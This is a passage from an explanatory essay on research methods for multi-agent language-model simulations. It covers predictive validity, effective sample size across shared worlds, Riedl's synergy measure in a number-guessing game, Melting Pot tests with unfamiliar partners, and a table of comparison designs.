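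Defenders' best reply is that some simulations predict accurately. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Hewitt and colleagues that covered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions of the treatments' effects had an adjusted correlation of 91% with the actual effects, compared with 84% for predictions by members of the public. In another study, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a separate agent. The agents predicted the interviewees' survey answers 85% as well as the interviewees' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

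If a simulation keeps predicting results it wasn't given, it deserves some trust even if nobody understands how it works. Anthis and colleagues accept that a model may match human behaviour by inhuman means, and they recommend simulations for now mainly for pilot studies and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. Relying on predictive success seems reasonable for questions similar to those already tested, but less so for simulated societies, because predicting how separate people answer a survey doesn't require predicting how they will affect one another.

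Small differences between agents and people can matter a lot once agents interact. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that many, plus 20 more for asking for exactly one point less than the other player. People choose a wide range of numbers, with a median of 17, while language models nearly always choose 19 or 20. Either number is sensible for one player, but a population that almost always chooses one of them doesn't resemble a human one.

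Studies of the agents themselves, such as Anthropic's swarm experiments, don't need agents that resemble people. The second half of the criticism still applies to these studies, because the order of turns and the available actions influence AI agents too.

### Ten agents and fewer than two observations

A market with ten traders produces ten profit figures, but the traders share one history, so a false rumour on the first day could change all ten.

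Let σ² be the variance of one agent's result, and ρ the average correlation between the results of two agents in the same world. The variance of the average over n agents is:

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the agents' results are uncorrelated, ρ is zero and the variance of their mean is σ²/n. Dividing n by the second factor, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, gives the effective sample size, which is the number of uncorrelated results that would give an equally precise mean. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective sample size of about 1.8.

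The effective number of independent agents in a shared world cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many agents are added. A hundred agents split evenly across ten separate worlds count as about 18 independent agents.

A single world can't even show how large the correlation is. In the simplest case, ρ is:

B / (B + W)

where B is the variance between the averages of different worlds and W is the variance among agents within a world. With only one world, a researcher can measure W but not B. If all ten traders end up rich, their profits may look wonderfully consistent, but the next ten might all end up poor.

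This is another reason to repeat whole worlds. To compare two prompts or two sets of rules, researchers should assign entire worlds to each. For example, Claude's ten peaceful residents in Emergence World count as one peaceful town.

Ten simulated towns without a theft can't rule out that one in four would have one. If thefts occurred in 26% of all such towns, the chance of seeing ten in a row without one would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Repeating the runs with the same model also shows only how that model behaves in that simulation, so a claim about AI agents in general needs other models and other simulations.

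### Is the group more than its parts?

Some results belong to a group rather than to any one member. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) proposes a way to detect such results from records of what agents did, without relying on what they said.

His test case is a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers have to add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

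Agents that all think alike tend to get stuck. Suppose the target is 137 and all ten agents keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. They guess 25, 12, 18, 15, 13 and then 14. Ten 13s add up to 130, which is too low, and ten 14s add up to 140, which is too high. The group can win if seven agents say 14 and three say 13, but nobody can tell them which agents should say which number.

Riedl's test uses mutual information (*I*), the measure behind Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents. Let V(t) be the group's error in round t, and Xₖ(t) agent k's guess, measured from an equal share of the target. One of his scores is:

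S = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − the sum over all agents of I(Xₖ(t); V(t+1))

The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next one. The second adds up how well each agent's guess alone predicts that next error. A positive score means that the group's current error carries information about the next one that the agents' guesses don't carry individually, which Riedl calls synergy.

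Suppose two agents each say 0 or 1, and the group's signal is whether their answers differ. If the signal stays the same in the next round but each agent's answer looks random, one answer alone doesn't help predict the next signal, but both together predict it perfectly, so S is 1 bit. Now suppose both agents always give the same answer, the signal is that answer, and it stays the same in the next round. Each agent alone predicts the next signal, so S = 1 − 2 = −1 bit. A negative score can therefore mean that agents duplicate each other's information.

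Short records can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl also scores shuffled versions of the data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round, which removes any lasting roles. Another disrupts the timing, which removes the agents' responses to one another. If an effect is real, the original data should score higher than the shuffled versions.

He ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules and a search strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

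| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | Did the guesses of three agents predict the group's next error? | Lasting differences between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 37% | No | In some groups |
| With personas | 44% | No | In more groups |
| With personas and thinking about others | 18% | Yes | In the most groups |

Riedl concludes that all three prompts produced some synergy, but only the third produced groups whose members had different roles and worked towards the target. However, the third prompt partly asked for this by telling agents to consider what roles others might be playing and to adjust their guesses to complement the group. The experiment shows that such an instruction can change how a group works, but it doesn't show that the agents invented the division of labour.

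The evidence for synergy is also weak in any single group. On the score S, about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The effect became significant only when Riedl combined the groups. He treated each group as one result, with its own target and no contact with the others, which avoided the mistake of counting 2,000 agents as 2,000 observations.

More coordination didn't clearly bring more success, since GPT-4.1 groups won about equally often with all three prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash groups won 60% of games with the rules only, 75% with personas and 71% with the third prompt, while Qwen3 groups won 51%, 71% and 58%. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles about what the others were doing, so Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they couldn't decide. All these models are now old, and results may differ for newer ones.

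A scripted baseline is useful here too. Ten copies of a program that always guesses the midpoint can generally win only if the target is a multiple of ten, which happens about a tenth of the time if targets are evenly spread. Groups of the small model Llama 3.1 8B won 11% of games when given only the rules, about as often as the script would. The better models won far more often, but random variation may explain part of their success. In an earlier trial, Riedl found that GPT-4.1 groups won more often when he increased the randomness of their text, which helps identical agents choose different numbers. A midpoint program with a little random noise would be a tougher baseline.

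Synergy doesn't show that a group was worth using either. A single agent choosing the total itself, from 0 to 500, would need at most nine guesses. Riedl says he isn't testing whether a team beats a single agent.

### Success among strangers

The agents in each of Riedl's groups ran on the same model, and agents that coordinate well with copies of themselves may have trouble with other agents. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, measures this directly. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They designed it for agents that learn by trial and error in simple game worlds, before language-model agents became common.

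The method has four steps:

1. Researchers train a group of agents in a game world, where the agents can practise with each other.
2. The makers of the test separately train other agents to serve as partners and opponents. The first group never meets them during training.
3. In the test, some agents from the first group enter the same world together with some of these strangers.
4. The score is the average reward of the agents under test. The strangers' rewards don't count.

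In some tests, the trained agents are the majority and have to cope with a few newcomers, while in others they are the newcomers and have to fit in with an existing population. Since the environment is familiar to the trained agents, a drop in the score suggests that the change in the other agents caused it.

One of the worlds has an orchard where apples grow only if somebody leaves it to clean a polluted river. In a group that trains together, two agents might end up always cleaning while the rest always eat. The group would score well, but an agent that has only ever eaten would be useless among strangers who take turns, and might get no apples if none of them cleaned.

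Training can produce such habits even when every agent is highly skilled. Suppose there are four equally good ways to divide a job, and each group settles on one at random. Every agent always succeeds within its own group. An agent that joins a different group and can't adapt succeeds only if both groups chose the same way, which happens 25% of the time. Testing agents only with their own group would not reveal this drop.

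Copies of a language model can have a similar advantage, because they tend to make the same choices. They may also not have to deal with partners that lie, refuse to compromise or let others do the work. A version of Melting Pot for language models could put one agent among different models and scripted partners that behave in these ways. Researchers would have to keep the partners out of the agent's training and avoid adjusting its prompt to suit them. They would also need the wide range of partners that Hammond and colleagues call for.

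### Which comparison answers which question?

The table matches each question to a design and the runs a researcher should compare it with. In every case, the researcher needs to repeat the whole run several times.

| Question | Design | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|
| Can this model do the task? | One agent with all the information and tools | A random or scripted agent in the same environment |
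| Can it coordinate? | Several agents with separate contexts, each with part of the information or work | The single-agent oracle, and the same group without messages |
| Can it coordinate with strangers? | One agent among unfamiliar models and scripted partners | The same agent among copies of itself |
| What does it tend to do? | Independent agents in a shared world, with nobody assigning their work | The same world with one thing changed, such as a hint in the prompt, a neighbour or an available action |
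| Does the controller help? | An orchestrated system | The same agents without a controller, the same agents with a fixed program in its place, and a single agent, all with equal computing power |
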